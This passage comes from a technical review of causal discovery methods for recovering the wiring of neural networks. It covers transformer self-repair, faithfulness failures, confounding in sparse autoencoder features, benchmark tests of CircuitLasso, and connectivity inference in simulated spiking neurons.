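While the name movers work, the backup heads do little on this task. Their outputs therefore vary little, and causal discovery may find no edges to or from them. The resulting graph would describe the undamaged network reasonably well but would not predict the effects of an ablation.

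Weinberger discusses a philosophical example with a similar structure. A dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so the terrorist sets off a bomb with his left hand instead. The bite affects which hand he uses, and the bomb explodes only if he uses one of them, but the bite does not affect whether the bomb explodes. PC would find the bite and the explosion independent and infer that the explosion causes the choice of hand. No graph is faithful to this distribution, so an analyst could in principle detect the failure, unlike the cancellation in a triangle.

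A network would behave this way in normal use if some ordinary prompts switched off a name mover and a backup head took over. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads do move names on more general text, so they don't only replace disabled name movers. When the researchers gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began moving names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that the name movers usually act first.

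Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds a draft answer and that many layers act to reduce its remaining error. If one head does not make its usual correction, a later head can correct the error that remains. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis and consider it speculative. It would not apply to every component, since other heads do not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token.

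### Normalisation

Normalisation can produce self-repair even when no component responds to the damage. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains.

For example, suppose the correct token has a score of 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If ablating the head makes the divisor 2% smaller, the score falls by about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

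The method of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the head's output with output from unrelated text shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens examined, and setting the output to zero shrank it on all of them.

Normalisation also creates opposing paths in undamaged runs. A stronger output from a head raises the correct token's score directly, but it also lengthens the stream, so normalisation scales all the scores down. In the extreme case, which real heads will rarely reach, the head's output points in exactly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Strengthening it then only rescales the stream, and normalisation removes almost all of the change.

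The models in these experiments were released between 2019 and 2023 and are far smaller than current ones. The results show that the mechanisms exist, but the percentages may be different in current models.

### XOR-type interactions

A small network can reproduce the earlier two-coin example from Marx and colleagues without the occasional errors. It computes a function known as XOR from two inputs $a$ and $b$ that are each 0 or 1:

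$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The output $y$ is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. If $a$ and $b$ are independent fair coins, $y$ is independent of each of them. $y$ is also uncorrelated with $h_1$, despite the weight of 1 from $h_1$ to $y$, because $h_1$ tends to be high when $h_2$ is high. A linear test would therefore delete the edge from $h_1$ to $y$ too. A more flexible test would keep it, since $y$ is 1 exactly when $h_1$ is 1.

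This failure occurs without any ablation, but it depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the researcher chooses prompts so that each input is 1 in 60% of cases, $y$ has a correlation of about −0.2 with each input, and about 200 prompts are enough to detect it. Changing the mix of prompts would not help with the linear example at the start, where the paths cancel for any distribution of $X_1$.

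Marx and colleagues instead propose testing for dependences among three variables at once. They cite tests that reliably detect such dependences in continuous data even when pairwise tests detect none. Their weaker version of faithfulness allows for edges that appear only when a variable is tested against two others together. Such a triple must contain a collider, and in a forward pass the order of the layers would show which variable it is.

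A search over triples is larger than one over pairs, because 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs but 487,344 triples. It would also miss interactions among more than three variables. For example, if an output indicates whether an odd number of five inputs are on, no test on three variables will reveal the connection.

Influences can also cancel in recurrent networks if a unit's effect on another depends on the network's state. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that in nonlinear dynamical systems, influences that vary across states can partly cancel when averaged. The data may then be indistinguishable from data from independent variables.

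### Perfect adaptation

Feedback can hide an influence even when the effects of separate paths don't exactly cancel. In perfect adaptation, a variable responds to a lasting change in its input but then returns to its original value. Blom and Mooij use a bathtub with a running tap as an example. Enlarging the drain makes water flow out faster at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow again equals the inflow, so the outflow at equilibrium doesn't depend on the size of the drain.

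A looped network could do the same with two units. Let $y$ receive an input $u$, and let a controller $c$ counteract it:

$$y = u - c + e_y, \qquad c_{\text{new}} = c + 0.5\,(y - e_c).$$

Here $u$, $e_y$ and $e_c$ are independent, have variance 1, and stay fixed while the network runs. If $u$ rises by 1 after the network has settled, $y$ also rises by 1 at first, but half of the remaining increase disappears on each loop. The network settles at

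$$y = e_c, \qquad c = u + e_y - e_c.$$

The final value of $y$ is independent of $u$, although $u$ acts on it directly. The correlation with $c$ is 0.58 for $u$ and −0.58 for $y$, so PC returns $u \to c \leftarrow y$. This graph correctly shows that $y$ feeds the controller, but it omits the direct effects of $u$ and $c$ on $y$ and adds a false edge from $u$ to $c$.

The measure-zero argument is weak here. The controller works for any update strength between 0 and 2, not just 0.5. It must carry its old value forward with a weight of exactly 1, but a residual connection does this by design. Even with a weight of 0.99, the correlation between $u$ and $y$ would be only 0.02, and a test would need about 20,000 inputs to detect it.

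The controller also violates the conditions for a simple model, because $c$ generally keeps growing or shrinking if a researcher holds $y$ constant. The proof that FCI works on data from loops therefore does not apply.

Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that systems of this kind are widespread and that the traditional defences of faithfulness, including those based on cancelling paths, do not cover them. He still thinks causal inference is possible, because a model can be right about one timescale and wrong about another. In the two-unit network, a lasting change in $u$ has no lasting effect on $y$, so a graph of the settled states may leave out the edge from $u$ to $y$, but a graph of the individual loops must include it. PC's graph is still wrong about the settled network, because holding $c$ at a different value would change $y$.

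Blom and Mooij show how adaptation can lead causal discovery to reverse an arrow in a model of protein signalling. In the model, the protein RAF activates MEK, MEK activates ERK, and ERK inhibits an earlier step in the chain. They simulated the system with and without a drug that makes MEK less effective, then applied a simple discovery algorithm to the equilibrium data. The algorithm returned MEK as a cause of RAF, the reverse of the direct activation in the model.

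Real measurements only partly supported the model. The drug raised the levels of active RAF and MEK, which the model predicts but a simple chain from RAF to MEK to ERK does not. However, MEK and ERK showed no detectable dependence, which neither model explains. At a significance level of 1%, the algorithm found none of the patterns it needs to infer an arrow.

One result weakly suggests that similar feedback could occur in language models. Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect fell when they added three times its output to the residual stream it reads. GPT-2 has no loops, so this head does not normally receive its own output, but a similar head in a looped transformer would receive it on the next pass. This would be negative feedback, although not necessarily strong enough for perfect adaptation.

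A researcher could test for adaptation by adding a constant to a unit's input on every loop and recording the unit's value at each step. If the value changes at first but then returns to its original level, the network has adapted, and independence between the unit's final value and its inputs is not evidence that they are unconnected.

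## Features, hidden common causes and the choice of variables

The Markov condition can fail regardless of the algorithm, because the recorded variables may have hidden common causes. Recording features instead of raw activations leaves out part of the network's state, and the tool that extracts the features can also introduce dependences that the network doesn't have. A poor choice of variables mostly leads an algorithm to add false edges, unlike cancelling paths and exact relations, which mostly lead it to delete real ones.

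### Neurons that share a concept

Suppose three concepts vary independently across inputs, with strengths $f$, $g$ and $h$ of variance 1, and two neurons in the same layer mix them:

$$n_1 = f + g, \qquad n_2 = g + h.$$

The neurons have a correlation of 0.5 because both respond to $g$, although neither acts on the other. If the table contains only the neurons, $g$ is a hidden common cause, and the PC algorithm draws a false edge between them.

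One reason why neurons mix concepts is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this term for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a reading along one direction also picks up others. For example, a layer with two dimensions can hold three concepts in directions 120° apart. The reading for the first is

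$$r_1 = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}f_3,$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. If the concepts are independent with equal variance, each pair of readings has a correlation of −0.5. The three readings also sum to zero, so any two are perfectly correlated given the third. PC therefore returns a triangle of false edges between three unrelated concepts.

The overlap can be much smaller in a wide layer, but it cannot be zero. For $d$ directions in $m$ dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs add up to at least $d(d-m)/m$. With 16,000 features in a 768-dimensional residual stream, the root-mean-square cosine is at least about 0.035. If few features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can suppress most of the interference, which is the idea behind sparse autoencoders.

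Shi and colleagues note that neurons can also mix concepts without superposition. A network may store its concepts in directions that are at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. Rotating the axes would then separate the concepts completely.

### The part an autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and its errors are partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations. A linear function of the activation predicted 15–72% of the variation in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and 70–95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same passages as smaller ones, so adding features removes only part of the error.

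Later layers use information that the features leave out. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions built from the features, the model's predictions got worse. The linearly predictable part of the reconstruction error and the unpredictable part each contributed in proportion to its size. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis of an 18-layer model that used 10 million features from a related tool, which replaces the MLP blocks. In that analysis, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output passed through error terms.

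A small example shows what this does to a graph. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be features from three successive layers, and let $U$ be information that the autoencoder at the first layer misses:

$$Y = X + U + N_Y, \qquad Z = U + N_Z.$$

Here $X$, $U$ and the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and the only real edge among the features is $X \to Y$. The procedure that uses the known order of the layers adds two false edges, $Y \to Z$ and $X \to Z$. It adds $Y \to Z$ because $Y$ and $Z$ both contain $U$, which gives them a partial correlation of 0.5 given $X$. It adds $X \to Z$ because $X$ and $Z$ have a partial correlation of −0.32 given $Y$, for the same reason as in the earlier example of an omitted attention head.

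The analyst could add each layer's reconstruction error to the table as another variable. The features and the error together reproduce the layer's activation exactly. But this brings back the earlier problem that a layer's full activation determines every later layer.

### Averages over token positions

A feature has a separate value at each position in a text. Researchers often average these values to get one number per text, which merges variables that may have different effects.

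Wahl, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables*, give an example that fits this case. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be a feature's values at two positions, and let two later components both attend twice as strongly to the second position:

$$Y = W_1 + 2W_2 + N_Y, \qquad Z = W_1 + 2W_2 + N_Z.$$

$Y$ and $Z$ are independent given both $W_1$ and $W_2$. But if all four sources of variation have variance 1, $Y$ and $Z$ have a partial correlation of 0.33 given the average of $W_1$ and $W_2$, so an algorithm that uses only the average draws a false edge between them. Conditioning on the weighted sum $W_1 + 2W_2$ instead would remove the dependence. But in a transformer, attention weights change from text to text, so no fixed weighting is right for every row.

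Averaging can also hide a real edge. If a component computes $W_1 - W_2$ plus noise, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ have equal variance, the component is uncorrelated with their average. Wahl and colleagues compare this to total blood cholesterol, which combines two types with opposite effects on heart disease. Studies of total cholesterol have reached contradictory conclusions.

Text length is another hidden cause. If a feature is active on only one token, with strength 1, its average over $n$ tokens is $1/n$. Two unrelated features that are each active in this way in every text therefore have identical averages, which vary with text length.

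### Competition between features

Some autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest features on each input and sets the rest to zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as a competition, because a feature can be active only if it is stronger than at least $n-k$ of the $n$ features. The cutoff acts as a hidden common cause. When one feature gets stronger, the cutoff may rise and set another to zero.

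Suppose three concepts are independent and equally strong on average, and the rule keeps only one. Each pair of on/off values then has a correlation of −0.5. If the third feature is off, exactly one of the other two must be on, so conditioning on the third doesn't remove the dependence between them. PC again returns a triangle of false edges.

The effect is weaker when many features compete on equal terms. For $m$ interchangeable features, the correlation between two on/off values is $-1/(m-1)$ for any $k$. With 256 features this is about −0.004, and a test would need about 510,000 inputs to detect it. But a few features may fill most of the $k$ places. In an autoencoder for the genomic model Evo 1, 71% of the features never turned on, even after the researchers centred the activations. If only 20 features compete, the correlation is about −0.05, and a test needs only some 2,800 inputs.

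*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) considers the fixed number of active features per token a key drawback of TopK. Its Mutual Choice method and the similar BatchTopK instead limit the total number of active features across many tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. This should weaken the competition between features within any one input. An analyst can also avoid this competition altogether by recording the features' values before the cutoff.

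Other distortions come from the way autoencoders learn. In absorption, a general feature does not activate on inputs where a more specific feature can replace it. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B for words that begin with S that was inactive on the word "short", where a feature for that word carried the information instead. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain only the general concept, 20% contain both concepts, and the rest contain neither. The correlation between the concepts is 0.5, but after complete absorption the correlation between their features is −0.33. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found the same pattern in an autoencoder trained with BatchTopK, because absorption improves reconstruction when the number of active features is limited.

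If the limit is too low, a feature can also absorb parts of other concepts just because they often or rarely occur alongside its own. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests that a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative component for Harry Potter, because texts about one rarely mention the other.

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days of the week, colours and years form curved shapes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Autoencoders covered each shape with many features, each responding to one region. If seven features represent the days and every input mentions exactly one day, each pair of features has a correlation of about −0.17. The features are strongly linked because they describe one variable, not because they suppress one another inside the network.

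### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, combine most of these choices in one method. They recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. They averaged the activations over token positions and trained a TopK autoencoder with 256 features, of which exactly 13 were active for each question. They took the 64 features that were active most often and fitted an acyclic graph to them for each benchmark.

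The method takes a table $C$ of feature values, with one row per question, and fits a matrix of weights $W$ so that $CW$ is close to $C$. It penalises large weights and cycles. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 edges. Meherab and colleagues interpret these edges as learned causal dependencies between concepts.

However, features from the same layer do not act on one another in a forward pass, even across positions, because attention passes information only to later layers. All 64 features here are computed from the same averaged layer-12 vector. The correct graph of direct effects among them therefore has no edges, and every edge in the fitted graphs must come from shared causes in earlier layers, the averaging, or the autoencoder.

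The main evidence for the graphs is the Causal Fidelity Score. It compares the effects of 20 chosen features with those of 20 random ones, and takes the average of the ratios, with each ratio capped at 10. Meherab and colleagues chose features in four ways:

| How the method chooses features | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing edges in the fitted graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
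| Largest activations | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

To measure an effect, they set a feature to zero in the table and recalculated $CW$. The predicted value of feature $j$ is the sum of $c_iW_{ij}$ over all features $i$, so removing feature $i$ changes the prediction by exactly $c_iW_{ij}$. The measured effect of feature $i$ is therefore

$$\Delta_i = \Big(\sum_{\text{questions}} |c_i|\Big) \times \big(\text{average } |W_{ij}| \text{ over its outgoing edges}\big).$$

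This formula uses only the table and the fitted weights. The intervention takes place in the linear model, and GPT-2 never runs with the feature removed. The same matrix selects the features and determines the size of their effects, so the score could be high even if every weight reflected words that tend to appear together.

The comparison with random features has another problem because, as Meherab and colleagues point out, random features often have no outgoing edges. Their measured effect is then zero, which pushes the ratio up to the cap of 10. If about 52% of the ratios reached the cap and the rest averaged 1, the score would be 5.65. Meherab and colleagues regard the capped score as a lower bound and suggest comparing only with features that have outgoing edges. Without that comparison, much of the gap may come from choosing features that have edges.

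The results across benchmarks also raise doubts. The random baseline has the same mean and spread on all three, although each has its own features and graph. LogiQA has the highest score, 5.77, but the paper's chart of prompt lengths shows almost no words for it, because the dataset stores each question's context separately. If the recordings used those prompts, the best score came from text with hardly any reasoning.

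Removing the penalty on cycles lowered the average score to about 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty helps to recover a plausible causal order. But features in one layer have no causal order, and the direction of a fitted arrow can depend on their variances instead. For two features with variances $a$ and $b$ and correlation $r$, an arrow from the first to the second leaves a squared error of $a + b(1-r^2)$, while the opposite arrow leaves $b + a(1-r^2)$. If we ignore the penalty on large weights, the fitted arrow therefore points to the feature with the larger variance, so rescaling a feature could reverse its arrows.

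The graphs may still usefully summarize which concepts go together in each type of question. Meherab and colleagues list using a single layer as a limitation and warn that the graphs are only partial evidence. Using several layers would give the arrows a physical basis, but it would not remove hidden causes. Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, allows arrows only from earlier to later locations, but it still linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often appear in the same sentences.

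### What FCI would return

Because FCI allows for hidden common causes, it can represent some of these dependences correctly. In the example with the missed information $U$, $X$ and $Z$ are independent but become dependent given $Y$. PC would return $X \to Y \leftarrow Z$, in which the arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ runs backwards through the network. FCI puts the same arrowheads at $Y$ but leaves circles at $X$ and $Z$. The arrowhead at $Y$ on the edge between $Y$ and $Z$ means that $Y$ does not influence $Z$, and the order of the layers means that $Z$ cannot influence $Y$. The edge must therefore come from a hidden common cause, written $Y \leftrightarrow Z$ in FCI's notation.

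This result depends on $X$ and $Z$ being independent. In a trained transformer, $X$ can also affect $Z$ through the residual stream, and $U$ will often be correlated with $X$. FCI would then keep all three edges with circles at both ends. Using the layer order would turn the circle at the later end of each edge into an arrowhead but leave the one at the earlier end. The edge between $Y$ and $Z$ could mean that $Y$ influences $Z$, that they share a hidden cause, or both.

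To rule out a hidden common cause, FCI needs a more specific pattern. For example, if two independent features influence $Y$ and affect $Z$ only through $Y$, FCI can infer that $Y$ influences $Z$ and that the two have no hidden common cause. The residual stream makes this pattern unlikely because it lets earlier features affect $Z$ without going through $Y$.

Suppose all 64 features come from a single layer, the topic of the text influences all of them, and each also varies on its own. Then no conditioning set separates any pair, and FCI joins all 2,016 pairs by edges with circles at both ends. An analyst who knows that the features cannot act on one another would replace every circle with an arrowhead. The final graph would correctly contain only hidden common causes, but it would not show how the features influence later layers.

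### Treating a group as one variable

Some of these problems disappear if the analyst groups components. Wahl and colleagues point out that a hidden cause does no harm to a graph of groups if it acts only within one group. For instance, the seven weekday features could form a single vector with seven entries, and their dependence on one another would no longer produce edges. Bhalla and colleagues also argue for interpreting groups of features instead of single ones. They found that which features were active together, or rarely active together, was a better guide to the groups than the features' directions.

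Groups of features may also be easier to reproduce than individual features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which some features changed when researchers retrained an autoencoder from a different random start. The unstable features still lay mostly in the same low-dimensional subspaces, so a group that spans such a subspace could persist after retraining even if its individual features change.

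The Markov condition carries over from components to groups, as Wahl and colleagues prove, but faithfulness may not. Suppose that $W$ feeds neuron $Y_1$, an unrelated neuron $Y_2$ feeds $Z$, and the analyst groups the two neurons as $Y$. The graph of groups is $W \to Y \to Z$, which suggests that $W$ influences $Z$, but $W$ and $Z$ are independent. The analyst can avoid such failures by choosing groups in which incoming influence can reach the parts that send influence out. In the simulations in *Learning Structures of Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups* (2015), violations of faithfulness were likely in sparse graphs but unlikely in dense ones. So although dense wiring makes much of causal discovery harder, MLP blocks and attention heads should be safer groups than collections of sparsely connected features.

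Grouping can also create loops, as Geiger and colleagues note. If $W_1 \to Y_1 \to W_2 \to Y_2$ is a chain through four layers, grouping the two $W$s and the two $Y$s makes each group influence the other. Grouping all the features for one concept across layers could create such a loop. Groups that stay within one layer avoid this. In a network with real loops, grouping by strongly connected components is also safe, as long as σ-faithfulness holds for the original variables.

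*Learning Structures of Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups* describes a case in which the colliders in a graph of groups do not show the true causal directions. This matters less in a forward pass, where the directions are already known. Wahl and colleagues prove that the assumption needed to find the connections carries over from components to groups. If two directly connected components never test as independent, their groups won't either. Exact relations still violate this assumption, so the researcher would have to inject noise as before.

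These guarantees apply to whole vectors. Reducing each group to an average brings back the false and missing edges described above. Keeping only the first principal component, the direction in which a group varies most, can also fail. Ninad and colleagues give an example in which two vectors are connected only through their second principal components, so this summary would miss the edge. They propose scores for how well the independences among the summaries match those among the full vectors, and a procedure, Adag, that adjusts the amount of detail in the summaries until the chosen score is high enough.

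Keeping whole vectors makes independence tests less reliable, and the problem worsens as the number of dimensions grows. Even a linear test that conditions on a 768-dimensional residual stream needs more than 768 inputs to estimate a partial correlation at all.

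## Tests against networks whose wiring is known

To measure how well a method recovers wiring from activity, researchers need a network whose wiring they already know. They have built transformers around known circuits, but most of the evidence for networks with loops comes from simulations of biological neurons. Methods that do well in these tests usually use information that causal discovery would otherwise have to infer, such as the order of the layers or the timing of each signal.

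### CircuitLasso on InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits. Yin and colleagues used it to test CircuitLasso, which finds circuits from recordings alone. They ran CircuitLasso on the 16 main synthetic cases and on one circuit for indirect object identification, the name-copying task in which researchers found backup heads.

CircuitLasso averages each activation over the tokens of a prompt and predicts it from all the earlier ones. If the matrix $H$ holds the recordings, the method chooses weights $A$ that minimise

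$$\lVert H - A^\top H\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1,$$

where $A_{ij}$ must be zero unless component $i$ comes before component $j$. The left-hand term punishes poor predictions, and the right-hand term pushes weights to zero. Without this penalty, the method would be a linear version of the procedure that tests each component against all earlier ones.

The penalty lets the regression give an answer in some cases where independence tests fail. In the earlier example, where $c = a + b$ and a later component $d$ takes $c$ as input, the tests find no causes for $d$. A weight of 1 on $c$ predicts $d$ as well as weights of 1 on both $a$ and $b$, but has a smaller penalty, so the regression correctly infers an edge from $c$ to $d$. It would incorrectly infer the same edge if $d$ instead took $a$ and $b$ as separate inputs.

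Yin and colleagues scored the results by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges one must add, remove or reverse to turn the inferred graph into the true one. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its refinement EAP-ig, both of which use gradients to estimate how much each edge affects the output. The table adds the score of a graph with no edges, calculated from the number of edges in each true circuit.

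| Method | Mean SHD, all 17 cases | Mean SHD, 16 synthetic cases | False edges per synthetic case | Missed edges per synthetic case | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 0.44 | 1.90 | 16.3 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 0.54 | 1.65 | 49.1 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 0.85 | 2.23 | 33.7 s |
| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 | – |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times faster. But the synthetic circuits have only two to eight edges each, so an empty graph averages just 3.31 errors per case, and CircuitLasso makes only about one fewer. It found about 23 of the 53 true edges, and none in four of the 16 cases. Missed edges made up 81% of its errors. About three quarters of the edges it returned were real, and nearly all the false ones came from two cases.

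The circuit for indirect object identification was harder. Judging from the averages, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each got about 16 edges wrong, while EAP got about 12 wrong, even though it did worst on the synthetic cases. This is only one circuit, but it is the only one in the test from a real language task.

A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso lowered the mean SHD over all 17 cases to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long. Nonlinear relationships therefore seem to explain only a small part of the error.

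CircuitLasso also had a large advantage over ordinary causal discovery because Yin and colleagues gave it the order of the layers. This fixed the direction of every possible edge and ruled out loops, so the method could not lose points for reversed edges.

Yin and colleagues say they do not rely on theorems that guarantee recovery of the true causal graph. Those theorems assume that there are no hidden common causes, that the noise is independent and that the equations have the right form. Transformers meet these conditions only approximately at best. The benchmark results are therefore evidence that sparse regression can find some strong connections when the order is known. They do little to support causal faithfulness, because the method does not use it to choose edges or directions.

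### Feature graphs without a known answer

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, where nobody knows the true graph. Each layer had 32,768 features, almost four times the number of sentences (8,551). With more features than sentences, an unpenalised regression could fit the data perfectly in many ways, so the result depends heavily on the penalty.

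The link mentioned earlier, between features for hunger and for words ending in "-self", comes from this analysis. Yin and colleagues call it spurious, which is plausible, but they base that on what the features mean. A network could learn a real connection between two unrelated concepts, and only an intervention would show whether this one exists.

They call another path anti-causal because it runs from a layer-8 feature for eating to a layer-9 feature for hunger, and people usually get hungry before they eat. The path could still be correct, because the order of events in people's lives doesn't determine the order in which a network computes its features.

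Yin and colleagues checked the feature graphs by removing features from GPT-2 itself, and found that the circuits were about as faithful as those from an intervention-based method. They also removed single edges, but only in the fitted linear model, so that check has the same weakness as the score for Causal Concept Graphs.

### A thousand simulated neurons

Biological neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes, and their networks contain many loops. In *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons*, Zaytsev, Morrison and Deger (2015) simulated 1,000 neurons, each with a 20% chance of connecting to any other. They tried to recover the connections from one hour of spikes, about 15,000 per neuron.

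Their method assumes that neuron $i$ fires at random, at a rate of

$$\lambda_i(t) = \exp\Big(b_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,r_j(t)\Big),$$

where $b_i$ sets its base rate, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, and $r_j(t)$ is a fading trace of neuron $j$'s recent spikes. The method finds the strengths that make the recorded spikes most probable. This problem has a single best solution, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse one.

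The method misclassified 0.73% of the million possible connections. This is a much stronger result than the same error rate would be in a very sparse network, because labelling every pair as unconnected would have been wrong for about 20% of them. The method missed about 1.4% of the real connections, and about 2.2% of the connections it reported were false. All the errors came from confusing weak excitatory connections with absent ones.

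The conditions were ideal because the researchers recorded every neuron, used the same neuron model for the simulation and the reconstruction, and supplied the correct transmission delay and time constant. In another simulation, they used a more realistic neuron model and estimated the delay and time constant from the data. The error was still only 0.70%, even though the estimated time constant was half the simulated value.

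Loops cause little trouble here because the method uses timing. If two neurons excite each other, the model has an arrow from each neuron's past to the other's present, as in an unrolled graph. The random firing also gives each neuron its own variation, which an ordinary forward pass lacks.

This variation can reveal wiring that the network is not using. Zaytsev and colleagues hid a synfire chain in a random network. In such a chain, groups of neurons pass a wave of spikes from one to the next. They recovered the chain's connections from activity in which no such wave occurred. When they simulated the reconstructed network and stimulated the chain, a wave travelled along it. An inactive backup head in a transformer, by contrast, has little such variation.

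### Recording only some of the neurons

Timing can also help when most of the network is unrecorded. In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) recorded 200 of 1,000 simulated neurons for 5.6 hours. The correlation between true and reconstructed strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory connections, which were about four times as strong in the simulation.

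Their method separates direct influences from indirect ones by frequency. They show that the correlations between neurons depend on the matrix

$$G = (I - V)^{-1} = I + V + V^2 + \cdots,$$

where $V$ contains the direct influences, $V^2$ the influences that pass through one intermediate neuron, and so on. Each neuron smooths the signal it receives, so longer paths lose their rapid fluctuations first. In a common neuron model, direct influences fall with frequency $\omega$ as $\omega^{-1.5}$, and two-step influences as $\omega^{-3}$. At ten times the frequency, a direct influence is about 32 times weaker, but a two-step influence is 1,000 times weaker. The effect of shared outside inputs also fades faster than that of direct connections.

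At high frequencies, the correlation between two neurons comes almost entirely from their direct connections. Transmission delays then separate the two directions, because each neuron's spike can affect the other neuron only afterwards.

A recording of a network's settled state contains none of this information. It is like keeping only frequency zero, where paths of every length contribute and no delay separates the two directions. This is why the earlier two-unit loop looked the same as a one-way model at equilibrium.

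Wakhloo and Mizera's method is also limited because it assumes that the network's overall activity is steady and that its neurons do not fire in large synchronised groups.

### The same wiring in different states

In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) show how much a network's state can affect the recovery of its wiring. They simulated 512 neurons in 64 modules and varied the background noise, the strength of excitatory connections and the length of the axons, the fibres that carry spikes to other neurons. They scored every ordered pair of neurons with a form of transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past helps predict the other's activity beyond what the other's own past predicts.

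With a low threshold and the shortest axons, the method found up to 90% of the real connections, but at most 16% of those it reported were real. With a higher threshold, it found at most 74% of the real connections, but up to 43% of those it reported were real. These are the best values for each measure and may come from different simulations. Even in the best case across all settings, only 53% of the reported connections were real, though random guessing would have given just 1–4%, the share of possible connections that exist.

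Accuracy was generally highest at intermediate levels of activity, between mostly random firing and network-wide bursts. In a burst, so many neurons fire together that direct influences are hard to tell from indirect ones. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) reports a similar failure after a few strongly connected "command" neurons were added to a simulated network. These neurons made much of the network's activity synchronous, and the estimates were then wrong even for the weak connections.

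Prompt choice could matter in the same way for a language model. If one topic makes the activity of most components rise and fall together, the recordings will contain little information about individual connections, however many prompts there are.

Results also depend on the measure used. Chambers, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble stacking mitigates biases in inference of synaptic connectivity*, compared seven measures on simulated networks of 1,200 neurons. Each measure detected a different subset of the connections and had its own bias in detecting pairs of neurons connected in both directions, the smallest possible loops. A weighted combination of the measures did better than any single one.

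By contrast, Tian, Chen and colleagues found that four common causality measures all recovered the wiring of simulated neurons driven by random input (*Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction*, 2021). They proved that, for spikes recorded in short time bins, all four are approximately functions of the time-lagged correlation between two neurons' activity. For example, mutual information is about half the square of this correlation. The approximation works best when neurons depend only weakly on one another, which may be why the measures agree here but do worse in strongly synchronised networks. Chambers and colleagues also used time bins as long as 80 milliseconds.

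### Systematic errors from hidden influences

More data does not always improve a reconstruction. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models* (Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a neuron responds to a stimulus, to other recorded neurons and to unrecorded activity. It finds that if several sets of parameters fit the data equally well, the usual methods can be consistently wrong in one direction, not just imprecise.

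Take two neurons with no connection between them. Both respond to a stimulus $x$ and a hidden influence $z$:

$$y_1 = x + z + n_1, \qquad y_2 = x + z + n_2,$$

where all four sources of variation are independent with variance 1. A regression of $y_1$ on $x$ and $y_2$ gives each a weight of 0.5, but the right weights are 1 for the stimulus and 0 for the other neuron. The regression has found a connection that doesn't exist and halved the effect of the stimulus. With more data, it only becomes more certain of these values.

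Adding a hidden variable to the model is not enough to fix this, because a connection, the hidden variable, or a mixture of the two could still account for the correlation. Sachdeva and colleagues found that the error largely disappears if the analyst first accurately identifies which parameters are zero. In the example, an analyst who knows that the neurons are unconnected can leave out $y_2$ and get the correct weight of 1 for the stimulus. But when the aim is to recover the wiring, the analyst is still trying to find out which connections are zero.

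They concluded from real recordings of visual and auditory cortex that common methods typically overestimate the connections between neurons and underestimate the effect of the stimulus. Estimates from a language model's recordings could be biased in the same way if its components share information from the prompt that the analyst has not recorded.

### Tests of the PC algorithm and cyclic methods

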